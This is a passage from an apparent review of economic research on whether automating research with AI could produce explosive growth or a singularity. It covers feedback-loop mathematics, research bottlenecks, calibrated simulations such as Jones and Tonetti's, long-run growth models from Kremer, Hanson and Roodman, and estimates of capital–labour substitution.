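With power laws, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. The third row, where growth is faster than exponential but has no singularity, could arise if A counted artificial researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Ord thinks this range is narrow, because a little extra difficulty in finding ideas would push growth out of it.

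His second argument, which has wider consequences, is that a real feedback loop takes time, since someone has to design and train a new model or build a chip factory. Suppose each cycle adds A² to A, starting from 1. In the continuous equation, A reaches infinity in the time one cycle takes. In discrete steps, A goes to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and is still finite after any number of cycles. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so A is finite on that date.

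Ord proves that a singularity in this stepwise setting requires both that the cycle times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum and that the improvements add up without limit. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 example satisfies both conditions. If AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, the faster computers let them do it again in one year, then in six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. If cycle times instead shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum is infinite, and no rate of improvement per cycle would give a singularity.

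Ord thinks it very unlikely that cycle times can fall close to zero. He describes a possible path in which growth accelerates as automation shortens the cycle, settles at a fast exponential rate once the cycle can shrink no further, and eventually gives way to a levelling off in capability. This counts against a literal singularity much more than against very rapid progress, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

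These results imply that measurements cannot settle whether a singularity will occur, because that depends on f(A) at every future level. Returns above 1 over an observed range are evidence for a singularity but cannot confirm it, and returns below 1 cannot rule it out. The choice of units also matters. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability. Ord notes that this length could go to infinity if a system stopped making mistakes on the tasks in the test, without becoming better at anything else. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise places the start of self-amplification at a stability boundary rather than at a particular level of intelligence. Its model includes the delay between research and deployment and the growing difficulty of research.

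### What could hold automated research back

In the rival theory of research described earlier, technology growth has a ceiling because experiments have to run one after another. If that ceiling is 3% and growth today is 2%, automating research adds at most one percentage point. Faster computers might raise the ceiling by shortening each experiment. Explosive growth would then depend on how quickly the ceiling rose with technology, which Trammell and Korinek think we can only speculate about today. Even with technology growth constant at 3%, output growth accelerates if machines also replace people in production, as in the previous section, though without a singularity.

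Creative destruction, in which rivals take an inventor's business, limits the reward for innovation. If a new process costs $10 million and earns $2 million a year, it has to stay ahead for five years to break even, and a firm that expects a better one next year won't fund it. Cheaper research shortens the break-even period and so allows faster growth. But explosive growth would need the time each innovation stays ahead to shrink to zero, leaving no profit to pay for the research. Many models of this kind treat capital as the only input to research and still predict steady growth. The limit comes from what competing firms would choose to fund, so it would apply less to a government, or to a firm confident of replacing its own products.

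Research may also need information that only real economic activity generates. Trammell and Korinek suggest that language models improved quickly because developers found ways to use the stock of text on the internet, and that further progress may require data on what people learn at work. If such information is a gross complement to computing power, a large population of artificial researchers eventually runs short of it. Better software would then speed up research only to the extent that it raised wider economic activity, a much slower feedback loop than software improving itself.

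Research consists of many tasks, and AI may do only some of them well. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of bottlenecks. In the simplest case, a project's steps are done one after another, and AI takes over steps that used to take 90% of the time. If AI does those steps ten times as fast as people, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast, and if it does them a hundred times as fast, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would speed up the project only tenfold, because people would still do the steps that took the other 10% of the time.

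*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this distinction into a model of AI research. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on the tasks that AI already does, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. In the example above, gains in efficiency can never break the tenfold limit, but every gain in capability raises it. If AI can do the tasks that took up 99% of the original time, the limit is a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon machines can do the last few tasks, which economic theory does little to answer.

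The answer probably varies by field. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a new drug or chip requires physical processes, while almost every stage of software research is digital, so AI can repeat the whole cycle thousands of times. A research explosion is therefore most likely to begin in software. As the previous section showed, though, even infinitely good software would raise output only modestly if other sectors are weak links. Faster growth in the whole economy would require AI to speed up research in fields such as energy, medicine and construction, where more computing power cannot always shorten experiments.

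## Calibrated simulations: the same theory with numbers put in

The condition for explosive growth in the previous section depends on a few exponents. Economists have tried to find their values by calibration, which means choosing parameters so that a model reproduces selected facts about the past. They then run the model forward. The results range from incomes 13% above trend in 2060 to a singularity within six years of automating software research. The same economists worked on simulations at both ends of this range, so rival schools of economics do not explain it. Anton Korinek co-authored three of the simulations below, and Charles Jones co-authored two.

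### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti, who both work at Stanford, calibrate their model to American business since 1950. Every task has one level of productivity for people and another for machines, and both can change over time. Firms move a task to machines when machines become the cheaper way to do it. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP, the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain) then splits into two parts:

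TFP growth = baseline + s × gap

The baseline is how fast people get better at the tasks they still do, plus any improvement that helps both people and machines. The gap is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs, in percentage points a year. Capital's share of income, s, measures how much of the economy benefits from machines' faster improvement.

Between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital earned 35% of income on average. Output per worker, adjusted for changes in the labour share, grew by 2.3% a year. Jones and Tonetti find the baseline by subtracting the part of that growth that comes from automation concentrating workers on the remaining tasks. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year and σ is 0.3, that part is 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year. The baseline is then about −0.1% a year, and the equation gives a gap of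 about 3.6 points.

On these figures, people have hardly improved at the tasks that machines have not taken over. Jones and Tonetti find this plausible. The official statistics already remove the effect of better education before measuring TFP, and a graduate today without a computer is probably little better at inverting a matrix than a graduate in 1950.

They then calculate how fast TFP would have grown if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. The tasks already automated would have become ever cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing instead of rising to 42%, so the gap would have applied to a vanishing part of the economy. TFP growth would have lost about 1.0 of its 1.2 percentage points a year, or 87% when calculated from unrounded figures.

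That percentage depends on what counts as automation. In this model, switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to growth by itself, because firms switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine improves, so a later freeze removes less of it. Freezing automation in 1987 removes 20% of TFP growth in computer manufacturing, 50% in retail and in software, and 57% in motor vehicles. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half. The calculation also assumes that machines would have improved just as fast with no new tasks to take over, though Jones and Tonetti accept that research effort would probably have shifted.

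### ChatGPT as a source of data

The most doubtful number is the 1.7%. Statistical agencies do not publish a count of the tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. For each industry, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people can do in principle and estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. The average share of tasks automated across American business rose from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called this measure the key "weak link" in their results. In the March version, they say they plan to repeat the exercise many times to obtain standard errors.

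The accounting depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast automation has been. If automation has been only half as fast, the gap falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 and the baseline rises to as much as 1.1%, so machines would account for almost none of past growth. The choice of σ also matters, though less. Freezing automation in 1950 removes at least 57% of TFP growth if σ is 0.1, and 134% if σ is 0.5, which means that productivity would have fallen.

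### Two calibrations and three endings

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add an idea equation with r = 1/3. The feedback loop between output and research now also automates more tasks. They assume that population grows by 1% a year and that people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year. They chose the 0.5% by introspection, to match the low baseline.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two values for the gap. The first run uses 3.6 points, the figure for American business as a whole, so AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second run applies the computer industry's 9.5 points to the whole economy. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. This run starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice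 the actual trend, so it does not fit the present. Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect the actual outcome to be a mix of them.

This is a working paper with a warning on its cover that the numbers may change. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the historical run is about a tenth of a percentage point higher at each marked date. In the computer run, the figure rose from 9.6% in March to 13%.

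Jones and Tonetti do each run three times, setting the share of tasks that machines never take over to 3%, 0 and −3%. At 0, machines approach full automation but never reach it. The negative value is a mathematical device that makes human tasks run out at a finite date.

| Share of tasks never automated | Capital's eventual share of income | Long-run growth, historical run | Long-run growth, computer run |
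|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Zero | 0.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 0 | About 36% | 19% a year | Infinite income before 2060 |
| −3% | 100% | Infinite income, after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the top row, growth eventually settles at the rate at which people improve at the last 3% of tasks. Before that, income per person would rise roughly eighteenfold, on top of growth of 0.5% a year, as everyone moved from the 19% of tasks that people still did in 2023 to the last 3%.

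In the middle row, the outcome depends on a single number, Φ, which does the work that r did in the previous section:

Φ = r × (θ_L + θ_K × s/(1 − s))

Here θ_L and θ_K are the percentages by which a 1% larger stock of ideas improves people and machines at their tasks, and s is capital's long-run share of income. The factor s/(1 − s) reflects the cost share of automated tasks and the use of output to buy more machines. In the historical run, θ_L is 0.5 and θ_K is 4.13, so Φ is about 0.95. In the computer run, θ_K is 9.96 and Φ is about 2. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times population growth if Φ is below 1. With Φ at 0.95 and the population growing 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow 19% a year, although it takes well over a century to get there. If the population stopped growing, growth in the historical run would eventually fall to zero.

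The historical run is therefore very close to the threshold. A gap of 3.9 points instead of 3.6 would cross it. In January, when they estimated the gap to be at least 5 points, Jones and Tonetti reported returns beyond the threshold. By March, they put the economy just below it, based on the same seventy years of history. Their forecast for 2060 changed much less, from 19% above trend to 13%.

### Simulations that start from more automation

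Davidson and colleagues' simulation starts when machines do all software research and 5% of research in other fields, and it reaches a singularity within six years. Those six years are not directly comparable with the forty in Jones and Tonetti's computer run, which starts at an earlier stage, when the economy still has to automate a fifth of its tasks. Davidson and colleagues also model a network of research sectors, whereas Jones and Tonetti use a single idea equation for the whole economy. The six-year result shows how quickly the feedback loop could run once machines do that much research, but the simulation does not estimate when they will, which a forecast would need.

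Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that advancing technology automates the simplest first. If the complexity of human tasks has no upper limit, people always keep some work and wages can rise forever. If it has a limit, machines reach it and wages collapse. In the paper's scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task a person can, full automation takes either five or twenty years. Korinek and Suh chose these timelines as inputs, so the simulation shows the consequences of each but doesn't estimate which is more likely.

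*GATE* (2025), by Ege Erdil and colleagues, is a model published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. It is an integrated assessment model, a type best known from climate economics that joins a technical model to an economic one. In GATE, more computing power and better algorithms automate more tasks, which affects the whole economy. Anyone can change the model's parameters and policies online. The results depend on these settings, so GATE is more a tool for working out what different assumptions imply than a forecast.

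### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues stop their simulations at 2030, mainly because their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics. The Anthropic Institute published their paper in September 2026. Anthropic sells AI, the technology whose effects the paper estimates, and the economists used its Claude model as a research and writing assistant. They say the views are their own.

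In this model AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work. A scenario consists of chosen paths for the share of tasks that AI can affect, how widely firms use it, how much it raises productivity per task, how often it replaces people instead of helping them, how many new tasks for people appear, and two frictions in the labour market.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
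|---|---|---|---|
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Closest published estimates | Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and those of the OECD | Forecasts by banks and consultancies in 2023 | Models of growth after AGI |

In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP grows by 15% a year. The labour share falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment.

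The economists did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, but they also surveyed 10,980 American adults. Using the median answers as inputs gave results close to the substantial scenario. The survey measures what the public expects, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do. The match between the modest scenario and Acemoglu's estimate doesn't support either of them, because the three scenarios broadly follow the range of published predictions.

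### Which assumptions drive the results apart

| Simulation | Pace of automation | Does research feed back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, historical run | Machines improve 3.6 points a year faster than people | Yes, slowly | 2.5% growth by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer run | Machines improve 9.5 points a year faster | Yes | Infinite income around 2060, unless some tasks always need people |
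| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of other research at the start | Yes, between fields | Singularity within six years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | Almost half of cognitive work by 2030 | Barely | GDP 32% higher in 2030 |

Two of these assumptions, σ and the pace of automation, work together. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that links Φ to quantities that economists can observe or estimate:

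Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1 − σ))/output growth

People's improvement is 0.5% a year, and output growth is 3%, or 2% per person plus 1% for population. Other values of σ and the automation rate give these results:

| Human tasks automated each year | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (half of ChatGPT's estimate) | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 1.7% (American business) | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.30 |
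| 4% (the computer industry) | 1.65 | 2.07 | 2.83 |

With σ at 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use, continuing automation at its past pace would be enough to cause explosive growth. If automation has been half as fast as ChatGPT estimates and σ is 0.3, growth would instead settle at about 1.3% a year, slower than today.

Every cell reproduces the same past growth because the model's general productivity term makes up the difference between actual growth and what the other terms produce. This term is a drag of 0.6 points a year with the baseline values, but it would have to be a drag of about 1.6 points with σ at 0.5 and the same automation rate. Anyone who prefers the higher σ would have to explain such a large drag over seventy years. Jones and Tonetti assume that the drag fades slowly to zero. This alone raises growth, and once the drag is gone it adds at least 0.6 points a year,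 more than the whole acceleration they project up to 2075.

The Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario assumes faster automation than in the past. For AI to go from performing almost no cognitive work in 2024 to almost half by 2030, it has to take over more than 10% of the remaining cognitive work each year. Machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks a year in American business after 1950, and 4.2% a year in the computer industry after 1987. The comparison is inexact because the historical figures also cover physical work, but the scenario's pace is clearly faster than both.

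Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labour productivity by well under 1% by 2030 in every scenario, including this one, although their paper shares an author with the one that produced the six-year singularity. Physical tasks still hold research back in their model, and four years is a short time for new ideas to accumulate. The model also omits some of the feedback between research and automation, so it cannot produce a singularity, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. They also leave out further improvement in machines that were already doing their tasks before 2024. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past growth to faster improvement of machines.

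### Objections to the slow path

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as his main example. He contrasts AI researchers who expect large effects within decades or even years with economists who expect output to be 4% higher by 2040. He attributes most of the disagreement to weak links, which economists treat as a serious constraint. His figures come from the January version of that paper. The March version, dated eighteen days after his post, includes the computer run, in which growth approaches 10% by 2040, so the slow view can no longer be attributed to economists in general. That run still includes weak links, which are why even a Φ of 2 takes forty years to produce an explosion.

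Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, goes further. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 and thinks robots will match a typical person at general physical work around 2030. He reads the slow calibration as putting that match in the 2040s or later. He objects that the industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have much effect on them. He argues that automation used to need a new machine for each task, but a system that learns many tasks could take over the remaining ones together. He also argues that σ stops mattering once the remaining weak links are no longer human labour.

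He accepts the model and says it should produce his forecast given his assumptions, so the dispute is about inputs, above all robots. His evidence is METR's measurements of task length and recent demonstrations of robot dexterity. METR measured work on a computer, and the extrapolation to physical work such as rewiring an old building is his own. He is also only partly right about σ, because he expects energy to limit growth after 2030, and how tightly it does so depends on an elasticity of the same kind.

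Jones answers with evidence from earlier technology. The number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50 million times since the 1970s, yet the share of income paid to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, as an elasticity below 1 predicts. In the May slides, Jones also points to self-driving cars, which have taken more than twenty years to develop since a government competition in 2005. But computers could never do every task, so their falling share is evidence about σ but not about how soon machines could do the remaining human work. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, but he argues that the large gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

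The blogger's version of the paper sets σ at 0.2, lower than the 0.3 used in March. In this model, a lower σ alone slows growth, yet Jones's growth figures rose between March and May. Other fitted values have presumably changed too, which shows how loosely the data constrain them.

### Why a good fit leaves the long run open

Jones and Tonetti use a curve with two free parameters to describe how machines' advantage over people declines from the easiest tasks to the hardest. They choose the parameters so that the model matches capital's share of income in 1950, 1975, 2000 and 2023 as closely as possible. Those four years cover the first 81% of tasks, and the rest of the curve is an extrapolation. A third parameter, the share of tasks never automated, sets where the curve ends. They state that historical data do not determine this parameter, so they try three values for it.

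All three versions of the historical run fit the past, and their income paths remain indistinguishable for the next 75 years. After that, annual growth slows to 0.5% in one version, rises toward 19% in another, and goes to infinity in the third. Growth figures published this century would barely help to distinguish them, so an economist who thought the three equally likely today would still think them about equally likely in 2100. In the computer run the paths separate by the 2050s, but an economist could use this only if they knew the computer run was the right one.

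Better estimates of σ and of past automation would narrow the range of Φ, and with it the range for growth over the next few decades. Long-run growth in this model depends on whether there will always be tasks that machines can't do, perhaps running a kindergarten class or calming a confused patient at night, and better estimates would not settle that.

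## The long historical record of growth

The calibrated models in the previous section give similar results for the past seventy years but different results afterwards. Growth changed too little over those years to show an acceleration, but the longer record does show one. World output probably took a thousand years or more to double in the ancient world, and it doubled between 2000 and 2019. This section is about how well that record supports a forecast of another acceleration. Growth here means growth of world output or population, unless described as per person.

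### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas in one model. Thomas Malthus had argued that population rises until income falls back to subsistence, so better technology produces more people instead of richer ones. The other idea is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that an invention is available to all, so a larger population makes faster progress. In symbols,

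Y = A × N^α × W^(1 − α) and g_A = c × N

where N is population, W is a fixed amount of land and c is research productivity per person. If income per person always returns to subsistence, population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology:

g_N = c/(1 − α) × N

The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the singularity path described at the start of this report.

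Kremer tested this on 37 periods since one million BC. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more population growth a year, and the fitted line passed close to the origin, as the model predicts. Population growth averaged 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.073% from then to 1600, and 2% in the 1960s.

He also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Regions with more land started with more people and should have progressed faster. By 1500 the Old World had 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and mainland Australia 0.026. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. If population size made no difference, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order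 of land area would be 1 in 24. This is better evidence for the mechanism than the regression, because it does not depend on estimates of ancient population growth. But it rests on four regions that also differed in land quality, and the model predicts only about a sixth of the population density estimated for the Americas.

When ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates less, but it can still accelerate. With the full idea equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to N^(λ − β × land share), so growth accelerates only if r exceeds land's share of income. This is the same condition derived earlier for an economy in which machines do all production and research, because as long as more output meant more people, labour accumulated much as machines would after full automation. Kremer's generous estimate of land's share in a poor farming economy is a third. If r were also a third,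 as estimated for the modern United States, such an economy would be exactly at the threshold and grow at a constant rate.

### Growth in jumps

On another reading of the same history, the growth rate stays steady for long periods and occasionally jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this pattern to world output since two million BC. His preferred version has three modes, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. He combined them with a constant-elasticity formula, which allows one mode to replace another abruptly or gradually. Farming displaced hunting quickly, while the industrial mode had not fully taken over when he wrote.

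Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If the next jump is as large, the world economy would double about every one to two weeks, and Hanson thinks the jump could come within a century. His forecast depends on only two jumps between economic modes, plus a third that he gets by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode. His alternative version, which adds up four modes instead of combining three, gives a next doubling time of under three weeks to four years.

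Hanson checked both versions by fitting them to data up to 1900. The four-mode version predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the three-mode version predicted 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version has also done poorly since 2000. Its parameters imply that output would double in about 13 years, but it took 19.

### Growth as a random process

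Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses a single equation for the whole period since 10,000 BC:

growth rate of output = s × Y^B, plus random shocks

Here s sets the overall speed of growth. If B is zero, growth is exponential on average. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of the world economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so the shocks have lasting effects.

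The equation has a basis in standard growth theory. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, capital, skills and technology in one generation. Output quadruples, since twice the inputs are now twice as productive. The next generation can invest four times as much, which triples every input and multiplies output by nine. Growth keeps accelerating as long as output feeds back into both technology and the number of workers.

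Roodman fitted the equation to estimates of world output that run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. He then simulated 10,000 paths, varying the parameters slightly to reflect the uncertainty of the fit. The timing of the explosion depends heavily on chance. In a sample of twenty paths starting in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC and others have not exploded by AD 5000. For paths starting in 2019, the median date of the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the fitted model, the probability that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69.

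That last figure accounts for the randomness of history and the uncertainty of the parameters, but it assumes the model is correct. Someone who thinks the model has a 10% chance of being right gets a probability of explosion of about 10% from it, and the 10^69 has almost no effect on the result.

Roodman's own test gives a reason to keep that weight low. For each date, he fitted the model to the earlier data and calculated the percentile of the actual figure within the model's predicted range. If the model were accurate, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were at low percentiles. The model did not predict the speed of industrialisation or the slower, steadier growth of the past fifty years.

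The fitted curve overestimates recent growth. Without shocks, growth on the curve equals 1/(B × years left until the explosion), which is 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%, in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The curve puts output in 2026 at about 1.7 times its 2019 level, while growth at the 2000–2019 pace would give 1.3 times. Earlier curves of this type have a poor record. One that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960, apparently in jest, put infinite population on 13 November 2026, and the hyperbola that Hanson fitted for comparison put infinite output in 2004.

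Roodman reads the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could expand enormously or collapse, though he does not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy collapsed instead of growing explosively.

### How good the ancient figures are

Nobody measured world output before modern times. DeLong (1998) built the series that Hanson used by observing a relation between population growth and income per person in data from about 1850 to 1950 and applying it to earlier population estimates (Hanson 2000). Roodman's first figure is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Output figures until about 1800 are therefore mostly rescaled population figures.

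The population figures come largely from one source, a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found that Kremer's estimates from 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The three models are therefore not independent evidence of an accelerating trend.

In the replies to Garfinkel, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out how much depends on the population in the year 1. Kremer lists 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The table shows what happens if the true figure for the year 1 was 50% higher.

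| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Doubling time, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

With the higher figure, growth slowed down during the 1,500 years before industrialisation.

Kremer anticipated part of this problem. Random errors would bias his regression against finding acceleration, and McEvedy and Jones seem to have assumed that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, which also works against his model. That answers the worry about bias, but the data can still be too noisy to show any pattern. When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population up to 1700, B came out between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes both steady exponential growth and strong acceleration.

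Archaeologists have a partly independent method of estimating population, based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) used this method and found that early farming populations in Europe grew no faster than foraging populations in North America at the time. This counts against a jump in population growth when farming began. Christiano distrusts such comparisons because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon evidence cannot distinguish between the two views at all.

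### One takeoff or a long acceleration

Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition", a one-time acceleration that did not continue an older trend but came when some barrier to growth fell around the time of the Industrial Revolution. He notes that most prominent economic historians give explanations of this kind. The revolution began in Britain, although China was similarly advanced and had something like thirty times as many people, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which population drives invention. He also points to modern countries with similar populations and very different growth. South Korea has at times grown about ten times as fast as North Korea, so institutions can hold growth back regardless of population size.

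Christiano mainly objects that a story with several separate jumps has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He also notes that growth kept accelerating after 1500, the period with the best data, and that two constant rates joined together fit those centuries badly. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few hundred years would produce the same pattern. They therefore disagree mostly about which kind of explanation deserves more trust before looking at the data, and better population estimates for antiquity are unlikely to arrive soon. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

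The choice matters less for forecasts than one might expect. Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes and gives significant weight to the possibility that there will be no more of them. But he notes that Hanson, who also believes in episodes, forecasts an even more dramatic acceleration. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, it is more likely than not to jump again, though he gives no date.

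### Why the acceleration stopped

Whatever happened before 1800, one part of the feedback loop no longer holds. In Kremer's model more output leads to more people, but in rich countries higher income now goes with fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Kremer's extended model, which includes this change, can settle into steady growth.

World output accelerated over 10,000 years, but income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Jones documents this rate as 2% for the United States, where neither electrification nor computing raised it. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the fall in fertility reconciles the acceleration with the constant growth. He draws on this record for his probability of explosive growth by 2100. A commenter on *Some thoughts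 on David Roodman's model of economic growth* objects that the past century does not fit the accelerating model, so the case for it depends entirely on the ancient estimates.

The steady 2% growth rate is strong evidence against the view that a sufficiently important invention speeds up growth by itself. It is much weaker evidence about machines that can do research. Electric motors and computers helped researchers, but adding more of them to an economy did not add proportionally more researchers. We would expect steady growth from such inventions whether or not machines that replace researchers would accelerate it, so the likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. The ancient record bears on AI only by analogy. If machines can do what people do, and more output buys more machines, the feedback that falling fertility broke would start again.

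### The chance of an acceleration by 2100

Suppose, as a rough calculation, that accelerations arrive at random at some constant but unknown average rate, and that every rate is equally likely at the outset. If a record of length T contains k accelerations, the chance of at least one more in the next period of length t is

1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + 1)

This is a continuous version of Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate how likely an event is from how often it has happened. For the rest of this century, t is about 75 years. The 150-year American record contains no acceleration, and the record since 10,000 BC contains two, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution.

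A period of growth can be measured in years or in doublings of output. World output has doubled about 15.5 times since 10,000 BC, and at its recent pace it would double about four more times by 2100.

| Record | Accelerations | Measured in | Chance of another by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 150 years | 0 | Years or doublings | 33% |
| World, 12,000 years | 2 | Years | 2% |
| World, 12,000 years | 2 | Doublings | 49% |

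The probability in the first row is high for a record with no accelerations because 150 years is only twice as long as the period being forecast. The estimates depend heavily on the prior assumption. An economist who treats 2% growth as a law would put the chance near zero, while Roodman's model implies a chance near 100%. If the radiocarbon evidence is right and farming brought no acceleration, the probability in the last row falls to 36%.

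The second and third rows use the same history and differ only in how they measure time. Measuring in doublings makes sense if economic activity creates the opportunities for a new acceleration. Hanson, for example, suggests that a larger economy has more chances to discover a faster way of growing. Christiano likewise expects the wait for an acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time. When time is measured in doublings, recent decades without an acceleration also count for far more than centuries without one in antiquity. If the Industrial Revolution removed a barrier that existed only once, neither measure is a guide to the next acceleration, because the past accelerations did not come from a process that is still running.

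## Estimates of the parameters that separate slow from explosive growth

History contains too few accelerations to show how likely another one is, so economists have also tried to measure the parameters of their models. The two that matter most are the elasticity of substitution and the returns to research, r. For each, published estimates fall on both sides of the value at which the models switch from slow to explosive growth.

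### Machines and workers

Economists estimate ε, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from how firms change their mix of machines and workers when wages or the cost of capital change. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2022) collects 3,186 estimates from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. Using 71 features of how researchers made the estimates, it traces the high average to three problems. The first is publication bias, which can arise because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense, so researchers are more likely to discard an estimate that chance has pushed too low than one that chance has pushed too high. The second is that some studies rely on differences between countries, and the third is that some leave out the condition that firms buy machines until the last one earns only what it costs. After correcting for these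 problems, the paper estimates a mean of 0.3.

The correction matters because, under the earlier formula, making a third of the economy free raises output 38-fold at an elasticity of 0.9 but only 19% at 0.3. More recent estimates fall in between. Jones and Tonetti cite Young (2025), who estimates 0.4 to 0.5 from American industry data, and Oberfield and Raval (2021), who estimate 0.5 to 0.7. All these values are below 1, which is fairly good evidence that machines and workers are complements today.

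The exact value is harder to establish, because estimates of the elasticity depend on the assumed direction of technical progress. If machines per worker have risen for decades while the labour share has stayed constant, an economist who assumes that technology helps machines and workers equally will conclude that ε is 1. One who allows technology to help workers more can fit the same data with an ε of 0.4. Young's low estimate comes with the odd result that capital's own productivity has fallen. Jones and Tonetti also find that capital's productivity in American business has fallen since 1950, by 1.0% a year, while labour's has risen by 2.3% a year. They attribute the fall to automation, which spreads the available capital over more tasks.

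### From capital and labour to tasks

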